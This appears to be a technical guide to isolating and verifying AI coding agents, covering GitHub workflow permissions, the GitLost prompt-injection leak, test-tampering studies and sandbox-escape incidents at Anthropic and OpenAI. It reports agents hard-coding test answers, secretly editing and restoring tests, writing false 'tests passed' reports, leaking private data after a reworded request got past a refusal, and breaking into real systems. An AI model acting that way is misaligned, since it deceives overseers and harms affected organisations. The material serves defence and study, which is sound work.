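| `actions/checkout` | Downloads the original commit again and keeps the token for the push. |
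| `actions/download-artifact` | Puts the patch in a temporary directory outside the repository. |
| `GH_TOKEN` | Gives the token to `gh`, GitHub's command-line program. |
| `BRANCH` | Builds a branch name from the run's number. |
| `git switch -c` | Creates that branch. |
| `git apply --cached` | Records the changes for the next commit without writing the changed files to disk. |
| `git … commit` | Makes the commit under a fixed name, address and message. |
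| `git push` | Uploads the branch. |
| `gh pr create` | Opens one pull request, with a fixed title and text. |

`git apply` doesn't create the changed files, so a later command can't run them by accident. The agent also can't influence the branch name, title or description. If the agent changed nothing, git rejects the empty patch and the job stops.

The tests belong in the `repair` job or in the pull request's own checks. Adding `npm test` to this job would let only working repairs become pull requests, but it would also run the agent's code on the machine that holds the write token. The jobs are separated to prevent that.

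Those checks may receive secrets. GitHub withholds secrets from a fork's pull requests, but this branch is in the repository itself. GitHub normally doesn't start the checks automatically when a job token has opened the pull request. A maintainer who starts them by hand should first read the patch and make sure the test job uses no secrets.

The `contents: write` permission applies to every branch the team hasn't protected, so the main branch should require a pull request. The team also has to enable the setting that lets workflows create and approve pull requests. GitHub warns that this is risky if people merge the pull requests without proper oversight. Requiring a code owner's approval keeps the final decision with a person.

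### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's product for running agents in Actions uses the same separation, with more stages. The user writes a Markdown file with settings and a plain-language task description, and GitHub's compiler turns it into an ordinary workflow. GitHub (2026) announced the public preview on 11 June 2026 and listed sorting issues and analysing CI failures among the intended uses. The product was generally available by November, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026).

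A team could instead start Claude Code or Copilot directly from a step in an ordinary workflow. GitHub argues that this gives the agent more privileges than the task needs, as InfoQ (2026) reported in February. Agentic Workflows is designed on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

#### Three layers

The lowest layer, the *substrate*, is the runner's virtual machine and the containers on it. It isolates the agent from the other components even if the agent's container runs hostile code. An attacker could break this layer only by exploiting a flaw in the kernel, the container software or one of the trusted containers, and the layers above might then fail too.

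The *configuration* layer sets which components the workflow starts, how they connect, and which container receives each token. The compiler checks the settings, pins actions by SHA, and can run security scanners. By default, it runs in strict mode and rejects any workflow that gives the agent write permissions or allows network domains by wildcard.

The *planning* layer divides the run into stages and sets each stage's active components, their permissions, and the data that may pass to the next stage. It limits a compromised component to its own stage and the contents of the files it passes on. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, this layer can't compensate for a token with excessive permissions.

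#### The agent's container

The agent runs in a container without its model key or any tool credentials. Three trusted containers handle its contact with the outside:

- The firewall sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy that permits only listed domains. Authors can add ready-made groups, such as the domains that npm needs.
- The model proxy holds the key for the AI service and forwards the agent's requests. GitHub warns that it doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. A hostile test can't copy the key, but it may be able to send requests at the team's expense.
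- The tool gateway starts each MCP server in a separate container and keeps the servers' credentials. The agent reads issues and code through GitHub's MCP server, which offers it only read operations. The gateway uses the Docker socket to start those containers, so a flaw in it would be serious.

An agent that repairs code also needs compilers, Node.js and other tools that are already on the runner. Reinstalling them in the container would be slow and require more network access, so GitHub makes the runner's copies available. In the March 2026 description, the container has read-only access to the runner's whole disk, with empty directories covering selected paths. The later documentation describes a mode that exposes only some system directories but makes the home directory writable. A workflow author who adds steps before the agent starts should therefore leave no credentials in the home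 directory.

#### Staged writes

While the agent is running, it can't create a pull request, an issue or a comment. It can only ask for one, and the request then goes through these stages:

1. Before the agent starts, one job checks that the person who caused the event has a permitted role. Another cleans the text of the issue or pull request, for example by removing links to untrusted sites.
2. The agent works with read-only permissions. When it asks to open a pull request, a component called safe outputs stores the request and the patch.
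3. After the agent exits, a further step searches the job's files for known secret values and masks them.
4. A detection job gives the stored material to a model, which looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. This job can't write to the repository. If it fails or reports a threat, the workflow stops before anything is published.
5. Separate jobs carry out the approved requests, each with only the permissions it needs. The job that posts comments, for instance, can write to issues but can't push code.

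The workflow's author chooses which kinds of write are allowed and how many of each, such as at most three pull requests per run. Fixed rules enforce these limits, so a planted instruction can't override them. The limits keep a misdirected agent from flooding maintainers with pull requests, but the three allowed could still all be bad. The detection model may catch a harmful patch, but it is a verifier and can make the same kinds of mistakes as the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex.

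GitHub also filters what the agent reads through the gateway. On public repositories, the default setting hides content unless it comes from the repository's owners, members or collaborators, or a trusted reviewer has approved it. Lowering this setting so that the agent can answer strangers' questions also exposes it to any instructions they write.

Other changes can remove the protection entirely. InfoQ notes that the safeguards don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that an author adds. Anyone assessing one of these workflows should review the compiled file like any other workflow file and look for jobs outside the staged path.

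### The GitLost disclosure

In July 2026, the security company Noma showed that an agent with no write permission and no visible secrets could still publish private data. Levi's *GitLost* describes an agentic workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue and replied with a public comment, and it could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

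Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive and included a question about a private repository. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent then fetched a file from the private repository and posted its contents publicly. The attacker needed only the ability to open an issue. Because the assignment was automatic, requiring one before the workflow could start did not ensure that an insider decided to run it.

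The model refused an earlier version of the planted request but complied after a small change in wording. The refusal therefore depended on the model's judgement, which a patient attacker could test repeatedly.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) points out that Noma used its own repositories, so no organisation lost data. The test shows that the leak is possible in a workflow configured this way, but not how many real workflows have that configuration.

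The agent's read access was too broad. It answered questions in a public repository but had a credential that could read private ones, which the ordinary job token can't do. The other controls were designed for different problems. A firewall can't stop data that leaves in a comment on GitHub itself, staged writes permit a comment if the author has allowed comments, and masking detects known secret values, not confidential text in general.

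Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, whereas Expert Insights attributes it to excessive permissions and a guardrail that the right wording could bypass. The second description fits GitHub's documentation better, since GitHub says there that staging doesn't correct an overly broad token. But the product could do more to prevent the mistake. GitHub had announced plans in March for controls that account for whether a repository is public or private. A rule against posting publicly after reading a private repository would have blocked this leak, regardless of the model's output.

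Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and suggested adding a note to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. When The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* appeared, GitHub hadn't added the note or responded to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Callahan (2026), also titled *GitLost*, reports that GitHub changed its documentation to describe the risky configuration, but didn't issue a security advisory or public statement. The two reports conflict unless GitHub made the change between the two articles, so teams should check the current documentation.

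A token that covers a single repository fixes this for most workflows. If an agent needs to read several private repositories, its answers should go to a private repository, or a person should approve each comment before it becomes public. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) lists similar advice from Noma, including limits on what an agent may disclose when it responds to an issue. The list also includes cleaning the issue's text, but this is the least dependable of these measures because the planted request was an ordinary sentence.

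## Checking what leaves the sandbox

In GitLost, private data leaked through a comment that the workflow's rules permitted. Every useful sandbox allows some output to leave, because the developer wants the repaired code back. That output is usually a patch, but it may also be a package for others to install or a report for someone to act on. People use all of these outside the sandbox, where its limits no longer apply.

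### Harm that starts after the merge

Suppose a planted instruction in the running example leads the agent to repair the function and also add an installation script to `package.json`. The script looks for login keys and sends them to a stranger's server. The sandbox has no keys and no network connection, so the script does no harm there. The failing test now passes, and the developer merges the patch. The next morning a colleague runs `npm install` on his laptop, and npm runs the script under his user ID, with access to his keys and the network.

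The same delay can let an honest mistake do damage. A build script that empties a directory may be harmless in a disposable container but delete real work when someone later runs it on a laptop.

GitHub runs a changed CI workflow outside the sandbox, possibly as soon as someone pushes the branch, with whatever secrets and job token the workflow can obtain. NVIDIA warns that a malicious hook in a repository's agent configuration can affect everyone who clones the repository. Standing instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, can also influence every later agent session in the project.

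The protected paths in Claude Code and Codex block some of these changes, but not those to `package.json` or the tests.

A package can contain files that aren't in the repository, so the team should rebuild it from the reviewed source instead of publishing the agent's copy. A report can be wrong. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 40 coding tasks that required a written report. In five of them, the model used its first command to write a report stating that the tests passed, before any test had run. It corrected all five before finishing, but anyone who read an early version would have been misled.

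### What each check can establish

A verifier can check a patch more easily than a command because the patch is a fixed text and nobody has to run it outside a sandbox until the checks are complete.

| Check | Evidence about correctness | Evidence about security |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The code gives the expected results for the inputs tried | Little, unless a test looks for a particular weakness |
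| Type check | Values fit their declared types, wherever the checker is active | Rules out some mistakes, but code that steals a key can have correct types |
| Static analysis (a program that examines code without running it) | Finds known kinds of bug | Finds known dangerous patterns, misses others and raises false alarms |
| Dependency check | Shows whether package versions match the approved list | Finds published vulnerabilities, but not a newly malicious package |
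| Human review of the changes | Can show whether the patch does what the developer asked | Can reveal an unnecessary script or connection, if the reviewer notices it |

Tests provide evidence only about the code they run. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) report its main figures in *Testing with Coding Agents*. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents added in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests raised this share in 35.9% of Java cases and 22.5% of Python cases. Coverage of error handling was weak in both languages.

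A test can also become outdated without failing. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode repaired failing tests. But the agents did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour, because they were responding to failures, which these tests did not produce.

Code can pass a test of every feature and still fail when the features have to work together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined them. In a database task, the visible tests covered joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test needed both in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden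 ones. Among the worst runs (the 90th percentile), the gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in code size, though size was only a rough predictor.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the intended job. Some of the gap is probably due to unfinished work, but one agent produced a "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. A developer deciding whether to merge should reject both kinds of code, but can't detect either from the visible tests.

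Human review can catch problems that automated checks miss, but *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of it. Someone may have read a few of them without commenting. A team that wants every patch reviewed should configure the repository to require an approval.

### Running the tests means running the patch

If the developer checks the patch by typing `npm test` in her ordinary terminal, she runs the agent's code with her full permissions before deciding whether to trust it. ESLint, a common static analyser for JavaScript, can have the same problem because it may run a configuration file written in JavaScript, which the patch can change. Any check that executes project code needs its own sandbox, without credentials and normally without a network connection.

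Hostile code may also be able to affect its own test result, because a test runner often loads the function under test into the same process as the test. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a default test runner that executed the model's code and loaded other files the model had supplied, and a stricter evaluator that compared the program's outputs instead. Making the test files read-only is therefore not enough to make the result trustworthy.

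### A separate environment for scoring

A sound arrangement keeps the agent away from everything that decides whether its patch passes. For the failing JavaScript test, it would work like this:

1. The agent's container stops. A program outside it copies out only the declared output, which here is a patch to the source code. Installed packages, caches, build results and logs stay behind.
2. The program lists the changed files and refuses the patch if it contains anything the task doesn't allow, such as a link to a file outside the repository.
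3. A fresh container starts from an image the agent couldn't change. It contains the original commit and the dependencies that the project had already approved.
4. The program applies the patch, then restores the tests, test settings and `package.json` from the original commit. It can add hidden tests at this point.
5. The tests run without secrets or a network connection. Where practical, a separate process outside the container compares the program's answers with the expected ones.
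6. The program records the verdict together with fingerprints of the patch, the tests and the image, then deletes the container.

Ghosh's scoring system follows most of this pattern. It copies the workspace after the agent's container stops and runs hidden tests on the copy in new containers. It then signs a verdict tied to the hash of each evidence file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file's contents change, so someone else can confirm that the verdict belongs to those files.

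In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet changed a test, ran it, and restored the original in its next call, leaving no sign of the change in the final files. The scoring system ran the tests again on its own copy, so a result from the altered test could not determine the verdict.

Sometimes the test is wrong and the repair has to change it. The scoring run will then fail because it uses the original test. The developer can run the proposed test in another sandbox and decide which version describes the behaviour she wants. She shouldn't let the agent's version replace the original automatically.

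### How often agents tamper with tests

#### Impossible tasks

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating by changing tests so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, a test might require a function for recognising prime numbers to reject 7. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

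GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of tasks based on real repositories in which one expected value in the tests was wrong. It cheated on 2.9% of short programming puzzles with the same kind of error. When the tests contradicted each other instead, the Claude models that cheated mainly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

Ghosh repeated the puzzle version with newer models. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (1.7%). All the passing solutions contained a special case for the faulty test, and none left an edited test behind. Sixteen of the 55 cheats Ghosh analysed were in the model's first version of the code, before it had run any test, so waiting for repeated failures is a poor way to detect this behaviour.

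#### Tasks with an honest solution

Agents tamper much less when a task has a correct answer, as most real jobs do. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three products on 154 difficult problems with editable test files. On the 145 clear problems, Codex wrote test answers directly into its code in 0.7% of cases and Claude Code did so in 2.1%. Gemini CLI never did, but it modified a test file in 0.7% of cases and deleted one in 3.4%. The deletions came after it had solved the problem and looked like misguided tidying.

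On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers. The share of hard-coded answers rose to 44% for Codex, 33% for Claude Code and 22% for Gemini CLI. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the pattern agrees with ImpossibleBench, which also gave models faulty tests. Correcting a misleading test before giving an agent the job may prevent some cheating.

More capable models can still cheat often on hard evaluations. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model found information about hidden tests or expected answers. Counting cheating as failure, METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.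 METR considers neither figure reliable. Hidden tests should be kept off the agent's machine, since a model may find files that nobody mentioned.

Agents' record in ordinary projects looks better. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 merged pull requests involving agents with 95,759 apparently written by people, all in 391 Java repositories. Within the same project and for changes of similar size, the odds that a pull request modified existing tests were 24% to 30% lower when an agent was involved, and the odds that it deleted tests were 23% to 49% lower. Agents added tests more often. The counts suggest that most test changes by agents are ordinary maintenance, but they don't show whether a particular edit weakened a test, and the sample leaves out requests that reviewers rejected, possibly because of test changes.

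#### What reduces and detects it

| Measure | Effect in the tests |
|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Cheating fell almost to zero, but honest performance fell too (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Make the tests read-only | Prevented edits and preserved honest performance, but special cases remained (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Let the agent stop and ask for a person | GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 (Zhong and colleagues) |
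| Forbid special cases in one sentence | Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 1 of 60 tasks instead of 22 (Ghosh) |

Instructions take little effort to write and are worth including, but they don't enforce anything. Read-only tests are a practical default for development, with hidden tests reserved for the final check.

Model judges find many of the remaining cheats, especially in short programs. Ghosh's judge caught all 55, while fixed rules caught 27. The judge also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes, but the behaviour it reported was real. In three, the agent had adapted its code to fit a faulty test, and in the other two it had tried to install a package. In ImpossibleBench, judges detected 86% to 89% of cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the repository tasks. Larger patches are probably harder to judge, though the two studies also used different models.

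Asking the agent directly can also help. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the model disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cheats. The report requires one more model call and can direct a reviewer to the right lines, but a later model may disclose less.

### Dockerless: judging a patch without running it

Some projects are hard to test because nobody has a working environment for them. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model-based verifier that reads the repository instead of running tests. The verifier is designed for training coding agents, which requires judging thousands of patches. It takes a description of the bug, the proposed patch and a reference patch known to be correct.

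Dockerless first writes two to four questions, such as where the repair should take effect and what else it could break. A separate model session investigates each question using read-only search commands. A final step combines the answers into a score between 0 and 1.

Dockerless reached an AUC of 81.0 on 500 attempts at repairing Python projects. This means it scores a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best earlier open-source verifier reached 66.7, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.9 when asked directly for a verdict. On 276 attempts from a benchmark covering several languages, Dockerless reached 72.1. The investigation added fairly little, since the trained model reached 78.3 on the Python set without any questions.

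Dockerless reduces setup work because it needs no project-specific image, installed dependencies or test scripts. Each verdict takes about three minutes on average, which is longer than a test run, but this was only 7.2% of the time needed to produce and score a patch. Models trained on its scores solved 62.0% of one standard set of repair tasks, compared with 62.4% for models trained on test results.

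An AUC of 81 is useful for choosing training examples but too low for approving merges automatically. The verifier also needs a correct reference patch, which is a larger obstacle because a developer with a new bug doesn't have one. Zeng and colleagues trained the verifier to reproduce test verdicts, so it may miss the same errors the tests miss, and they didn't evaluate it on malicious patches. Reading a patch avoids the danger of executing it, but text in the patch could still influence the model that reads it.

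### An acceptance procedure

OpenAI advises developers to start with no uncommitted changes, give the agent a separate branch, and treat its patch like any other pull request. The following procedure adds the separate scoring environment:

1. Extract the patch and ask the agent what it changed, why, and what remains uncertain.
2. Sort the changed files with a program that the agent can't edit.
3. Run the checks in a fresh sandbox, using the original tests and settings.
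4. Have a person read the changes, starting with the files listed below.
5. Merge the exact version that passed the checks and received approval.

These files always need a person's review:

- **Files that start programs:** package scripts, build files, container files, CI workflows and editor tasks.
- **Dependency files:** the package list, the lock file that fixes exact versions, and registry settings.
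- **Files that decide a check's result:** tests, sample data, saved expected outputs, skipped-test markers, and settings for type checks or static analysis. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes changes to most of these test files as possible tampering.
- **Sensitive code:** anything that handles sign-in, permissions, secrets or network connections, or starts another program.
- **Files that are hard to read:** binary files, generated code and links to other files. GitHub may collapse large or generated files in its comparison view, so the reviewer has to open them.

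A patch that changes agent settings or standing instructions should fail automatically, in line with NVIDIA's rule that agents never edit them.

Very few changes can safely pass without someone reading them. If an agent only reformatted files, a program can run the team's formatter on the originals and accept the patch if the result matches exactly. Corrections to ordinary prose can pass if they don't touch commands, links or text that agents treat as instructions. Someone should review any change to application code that will be run outside a sandbox, even if the change is one line and every test passes.

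The approval has to apply to one exact version. On GitHub, the reviewer can note the full commit hash, and the repository can cancel approvals whenever someone pushes another commit. It should also require the branch to include the latest main branch. Otherwise, GitHub may combine the reviewed patch with newer code that nobody tested alongside it. The developer can then merge with a condition:

```sh
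gh pr merge 128 --squash --match-head-commit "$REVIEWED"
```

Here `128` is the pull request's number and `REVIEWED` holds the approved commit hash. If the branch has changed since the review, the merge fails. The `--squash` option creates a new commit with a different hash, so she compares the files afterwards:

```sh
git fetch origin
git rev-parse "$REVIEWED^{tree}" "$MERGED^{tree}"
```

`MERGED` holds the new commit's hash. The second command prints a fingerprint of all the files in each commit, and the two fingerprints should match. If the project publishes a package, a clean job should build it from the merged commit.

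## Testing and monitoring the limits

The scoring container in the previous section should have no secrets and no network connection. If someone forgets the option that disables the network, the tests still pass, and nobody notices that the container can reach the internet. Ordinary work seldom tries what a sandbox forbids, so someone has to try the forbidden actions on purpose to check that they fail.

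A missing component is just as hard to notice. When Claude Code runs without its sandbox because bubblewrap isn't installed, `npm test` behaves as usual, and tests that the sandbox used to block may start passing. Likewise, if the developer mounts the folder above her repository by mistake, the tests still have every file they need, but a hostile dependency could also read files outside the repository.

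A rule can also protect the wrong path. According to Anthropic's sandbox guide, `/srv/keys` is an absolute path in the sandbox's own settings. In a `Read` permission rule, it means a directory inside the project, and the absolute path is written `//srv/keys`. A developer who confuses the two protects a directory that may not exist and leaves the real keys readable. Even a correct `Read` deny rule has no effect if it is in the user's settings and a script starts Claude Code with a `--setting-sources` list that omits them, because Claude Code then builds the sandbox without that rule.

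### Harmless probes

Before starting, the developer puts a file containing a dummy credential in the folder where she keeps her real ones. She also picks a server she controls that isn't on the allowlist.

| Probe | Expected result | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Create the file `~/sandbox-probe`, outside the workspace | An error, or a file that exists only inside the container | The sandbox is off, or a writable path or mount is too broad. Commands could change startup files. |
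| Read the dummy credential | The command can't print the made-up value | A deny rule is missing or wrong, or a mount includes the home directory. Real keys beside it are probably readable too. |
| Connect to the unlisted server | The proxy refuses, the name lookup fails, or the network is unreachable | A route bypasses the network rules, or the allowlist is too broad. |
| From a cloud machine, request the provider's internal metadata address | No answer from the metadata service | Commands may be able to obtain the machine's own cloud credentials. Even an error message from the service means that they can reach it. |
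| In a CI job that should only read, use the job token to create a branch called `sandbox-probe` | GitHub refuses permission | The job's `permissions` are too wide. |
| In a container limited to 256 processes, start 300 copies of `sleep 30` | The shell reports that it can't start any more | The limit is missing, so one runaway test could exhaust the machine. |
| On a disposable machine without the sandbox component, start the agent and ask for a harmless command | The agent exits with an error, or refuses the command | The agent runs commands with the user's full permissions whenever the sandbox breaks. |

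The credential probe fails in both Claude Code and Codex with default settings, because they let commands read most of the disk. If a probe creates a file or branch that should have been blocked, the developer deletes it and fixes the setting before running the agent again.

A probe has to run the same way as the agent's commands. In Claude Code, the developer asks Claude to run each line, because a line she types at the `!` prompt usually runs outside the sandbox and so doesn't test it. If Claude offers to retry a blocked command without the sandbox, she declines. For Codex, OpenAI documents `codex sandbox linux`, with versions for macOS and Windows, which runs the command that follows it in the sandbox. On a Mac, the `--log-denials` option helps show what the sandbox blocked. In the container script, she replaces `npm test` with the probe, and in CI she adds the probe as a step in the job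 under test.

Each probe also has to be able to succeed when nothing blocks it. A connection to a server that happens to be down fails with or without a sandbox, and the job-token probe fails for the wrong reason if the step never received the token. She can rule this out by running each probe first where it should work, such as in an ordinary terminal or a test repository where the token may write. It also helps to write down beforehand what counts as a pass, as Prasakis did when comparing sandboxes, because it is easy to mistake an unclear error message for evidence that the limit worked.

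### Failing closed

A control fails closed if work stops when the control breaks, and fails open if work continues without it. A setting that is supposed to make a control fail closed needs a test like any other, because nobody sees its effect until the control breaks.

In Claude Code, the setting to test is `failIfUnavailable`. Claude Code checks for its components at startup, so the tester should restart it after removing a component.

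The same test applies to the software around the agent. With the proxy stopped, `npm install` should fail rather than connect directly. With the container engine stopped, the launch script should report an error rather than run `npm test` on the host. Someone may have added that fallback, and only a test with the engine stopped is likely to reveal it.

If the sandbox fails closed, an update that breaks bubblewrap will stop every agent in the company at once. People under pressure may then turn the sandbox off. An error message with the name of the missing component and instructions for installing it makes this less likely.

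### When to repeat the probes

The probes should run again after every change to the image, the agent or the policy. A new image may lack a component or start processes as root. A new version of the agent may treat old settings differently. For example, Claude Code's strict sandbox mode used to cover commands typed at the `!` prompt in every session, but since version 2.1.260 it covers them only in some. Policy changes can also have wider effects than expected, because Claude Code combines the path lists from several settings files instead of replacing one with another. A directory that one file makes writable therefore stays writable even if another file's list omits it.

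OpenAI's technical report on its July incident, described below, warns that gaps also come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. No single change would have prompted a test, so the probes should also run on a schedule. The file, credential and network probes take seconds. A CI job can run them in the agent's container before the agent starts, and stop if any forbidden action succeeds. The missing-component probe needs its own machine, but it needs to run only when there is a new image or agent version.

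### What to record outside the sandbox

Probes test the limits at one moment, and logs cover the time in between. The logs should go to a machine or account that the agent can't write to. Four kinds of record are worth keeping:

- **Process starts**, with the program, its arguments, its parent process and the time. The host can record these for a container, but a virtual machine has to send them out as they happen.
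- **Refused file and network requests.** A read-only mount returns an error to the program and by default leaves no record. On Linux, an administrator can set the audit system to log file requests that fail.
- **Proxy decisions**, including the connections it allowed. The files in the Cowork leak went to a permitted domain, so a list of refusals alone would not have included the upload.
- **Credential use**, from the credential proxy and from the service that accepted the credential. The planted credential can also serve as an alarm if the team replaces the made-up value with a genuine key that has no permissions. Any attempt to use that key then appears in the provider's records, and no ordinary test should need it.

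These records show what happened but not what the user asked for. In OpenAI's own setup, security staff compare them with Codex's logs, which add the user's request, the approval decisions and the results of each command. Codex exports these logs only if someone turns the export on, and it leaves out the text of prompts by default, though OpenAI includes it for its own staff. Prompts and command output can contain source code and passwords, so a team that collects them has to restrict who can read the logs.

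### Reading one refused connection

Suppose a dependency in the running example tries to contact an unlisted server. A simplified log, combining process starts with the proxy's decisions, might look like this:

```
09:14:02  job 4182  start    npm test
09:14:05  job 4182  start    node (parent: jest)
09:14:06  job 4182  network  DENY files.example.net:443, not on allowlist
09:14:07  job 4182  exit     npm test, status 1
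```

The developer sees a test fail with a connection error. The cause may be harmless, such as a new test that downloads sample data, or it may be a dependency trying to send data out.

When the proxy refuses a connection, a good first step is to run the last passing commit, with its old dependencies, in the same sandbox. If the proxy refuses the same connection, the policy or the image has probably changed. If the refusal appears only with the new code, the developer can search the patch and the updated packages for the server's name. Finding it in a documented download step suggests a broken build. If nothing in the project mentions the server, the developer needs to find out why the code contacts it before anyone allows the connection.

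The events around a refused connection also help show whether it is suspicious. Software that has lost a connection it needs usually tries the same address a few times and gives up. Attempts at several unrelated addresses are more suspicious, and so is a refused connection just after a refused read of a credential file. A single refused request to the metadata address is probably routine if it comes from a test that uses Amazon's programming libraries, because they may try that address on their own when they find no other credentials.

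OpenAI's staff sort such alerts into expected behaviour, harmless mistakes and cases that need escalation. Since July, the company has expected responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A team repairing tests can be stricter and stop the job at once, since restarting it usually takes only minutes.

### Anthropic's open evaluation network

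In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find hidden information on a simulated network built by an outside partner, Irregular. A misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company believed the environment had no internet access and had told the models so in its prompts.

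Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Among 141,006 runs, it found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about six months. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

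Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path before the exercises would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The connection probe in the table is a simple check of that kind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had relied largely on the environment's configuration alone. Anthropic now asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, and its own monitor blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Prompts must now forbid internet use instead of stating that there is no internet access.

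Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly an operational failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, the one that blocks actions as they happen worked reliably. Another, which reads transcripts afterwards, would have missed the case that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. A network log would still record the connection, regardless of the model's reasoning.

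### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's July incident began in containers that were supposed to have restricted network access. An internal service supplied their software packages, so they had no need to contact public registries. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated this sandbox. The models still reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package service, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

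An internal team had already seen forbidden internet access in late May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an evaluation that was using the package service in unintended ways, but advised that the run could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July, while investigating another alert from the day before. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Better logging alone would not have been enough, because the June alert had reached people who could have stopped the run.

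OpenAI removed the package service from that environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network limits. It is also adding automated probes and tripwires. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a different one.

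### What passing the probes does not prove

The connection probe would probably have passed in OpenAI's environment, because the network controls blocked a model's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July. The model then got out through the package service. The probes try only ordinary actions whose correct results are already known, so they can find configuration mistakes, such as a wrong path or a forgotten route, but not an unknown flaw in a kernel or a proxy.

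Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to run a more demanding test, in which the model under evaluation examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to get out. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, and the test is run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This may reveal flaws that a fixed list of probes would miss, but a failed attempt shows only that this model didn't find a way out in the time it had.

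A developer who wants her tests repaired hardly needs an exercise on that scale. She can reduce the risk from unknown flaws with less effort by installing kernel and proxy updates promptly and removing any sandbox service the job doesn't use.
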